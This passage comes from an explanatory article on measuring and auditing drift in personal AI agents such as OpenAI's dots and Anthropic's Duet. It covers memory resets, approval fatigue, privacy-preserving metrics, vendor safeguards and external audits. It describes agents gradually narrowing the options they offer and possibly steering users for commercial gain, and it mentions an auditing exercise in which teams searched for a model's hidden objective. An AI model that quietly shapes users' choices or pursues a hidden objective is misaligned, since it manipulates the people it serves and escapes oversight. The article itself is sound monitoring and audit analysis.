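After the team rolls back the model, the agent's memory may still contain "prefers mornings", and the user's colleagues may have planned around her morning meetings. A full reset may remove too much. Resetting a dot, for example, deletes its conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks together, according to Search Engine Journal. If the developer lets users edit single memories, they can remove the mistaken preference and keep the rest. The old model will also drift again if the team retrains it on acceptances collected while offers were narrow, so the team should collect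 more varied data before retraining.

That means more exploration, which will lower the acceptance rate for a while. The team should write down the expected fall in advance, or somebody may cancel the exploration because of it.

Asking the user is most useful when the log can't show why her choices have changed. For example, if she has started choosing morning times without the agent's help, she may have a new childcare arrangement. But questions take up attention, and workshop participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The agent should therefore ask only users whose pattern has changed, perhaps once every two months at most, and the team should record how many don't answer.

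Requests for approval have a similar problem. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" and explains that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", as Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports. A team that finds careless approvals should remove requests about actions that are harmless and easy to reverse, rather than add another confirmation step, which would probably make people more careless. Duet still requires approval for every payment and account creation.

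### Keeping calendar data private

A log detailed enough to detect drift can also reveal medical appointments, job interviews and religious observance. It also contains information about colleagues, who never agreed to take part. Removing names is not enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity can still help someone identify its user, according to one of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed.

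Most of the measures need very little of this. To calculate the entropy of offers, the software needs the time band and the kind of meeting, but not the meeting's title or the invitees' names. It can calculate this inside the user's account and send the team a single number, such as 0.85 bits. The team has to calculate each user's entropy before averaging anyway. Measuring later corrections requires a little more data, but a record such as "moved once, by the user" is usually enough.

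Auditing the cases where the agent stayed silent is harder to do privately, because somebody has to read the messages. If the reader is not the user, the team needs the user's agreement and should remove names before the messages are read.

OpenAI has described a system, Private Safety Processing, that looks for misuse by analysing related interactions from business customers without letting OpenAI staff see the content. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), the system sends OpenAI only a defined signal about the type of activity. The data stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in a planned version, on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. A developer could use a similar arrangement to report that an assistant's offers to a user had narrowed.

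The team can make yearly comparisons without keeping calendars for a year if it stores the monthly share of meetings in each time band and deletes the underlying entries after a few weeks. The team must also explain what deletion covers. With both dots and Duet, disconnecting an app stops new access but does not erase what the agent has already stored, so a user who disconnects her calendar may wrongly assume that her data is gone. If she asks the company to delete her records, it can still keep a count of how many people left her group.

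### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The published safeguards for dots and Duet mostly concern single actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set what a dot may do, and a separate check before a dot acts. Duet has a similar check. Help Net Security reports that it runs outside the model doing the task and assesses whether each action matches the user's intent. Another program looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages.

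These checks protect users from unwanted payments and leaks, but they are unlikely to detect drift. Suppose a scheduling agent makes 80 proposals in a month, and 68 of them are for early mornings. Each proposal may match what the user wants from that meeting, and there would be no reason for a program that examines them one at a time to stop any.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives figures of this kind for an earlier product. The agent asked for confirmation in 91 per cent of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked 99.9 per cent of the time before sending high-stakes messages and every time before completing a financial transaction. OpenAI switched off that agent's memory at launch so that attackers could not use it to extract data. Dots have memory and can adapt to one person over months, so tests of single tasks reveal less about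 them.

In its announcement of wider access to dots, OpenAI reports that they have become better at remembering how a user likes to work and at checking in at the right time, but it gives no figures for either improvement. The announcement also omits how many suggestions users accept, how often a dot stays silent, how varied its suggestions are and what users choose without them. It refers readers to a separate system card for more on how OpenAI tests its safety protections. Anthropic's statements in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) cover approvals, passwords, sensitive data and hidden instructions, but include no measure of narrowing or shaping. From these sources alone, users can't tell whether either assistant has narrowed what it offers them.

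### Who checks the maker?

If a company finds drift in its own agent, correcting it may lower the acceptance rate. The company may also earn more from some suggestions than from others. Dots can order groceries through Instacart and dinner through DoorDash, and Duet can suggest plugins. ETV Bharat reports that Duet's background work may use up a subscriber's allowance sooner than chatting would, which could encourage upgrades. These incentives give outsiders a reason to want evidence from someone other than the companies, though they don't show that either company steers its users.

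Participants in the NIST workshops described a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one asked how anyone can trust companies to monitor their own compliance. Even with better incentives, incident reports would be a poor way to find drift. If an agent stops suggesting afternoon times to an office worker, she has no incident to report. Rao and colleagues cite the problem of harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one case.

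An outside auditor could deal with some of this. Before launch, the company would give the auditor its measures, baselines and alarm limits, so that it couldn't quietly change them after a bad month. The auditor would check that the software withholds suggestions at random, and would recalculate a sample of the results on the company's own systems, so that no calendar data leaves them. It could also test the alarms by altering a copy of the log, replacing a few more afternoon offers with morning ones each week, and seeing when the alarms go off.

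How useful such an audit is will depend on the auditor's access. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. An auditor who could only use the finished scheduling agent would likewise see its suggestions but not the options it had dropped. The company may also need users' consent to share activity logs legally, so it should ask for that consent when people sign up. Since drift takes months to develop, a single inspection at launch would miss it. Workshop participants noted that outside evaluations are often one-off events and asked how to build something lasting.

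On 29 September OpenAI and five other leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. CityNews reports that each company would set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and have a committee of its board evaluate the findings. An auditor assessing a company's controls would examine narrowing and shaping only if the controls covered them.
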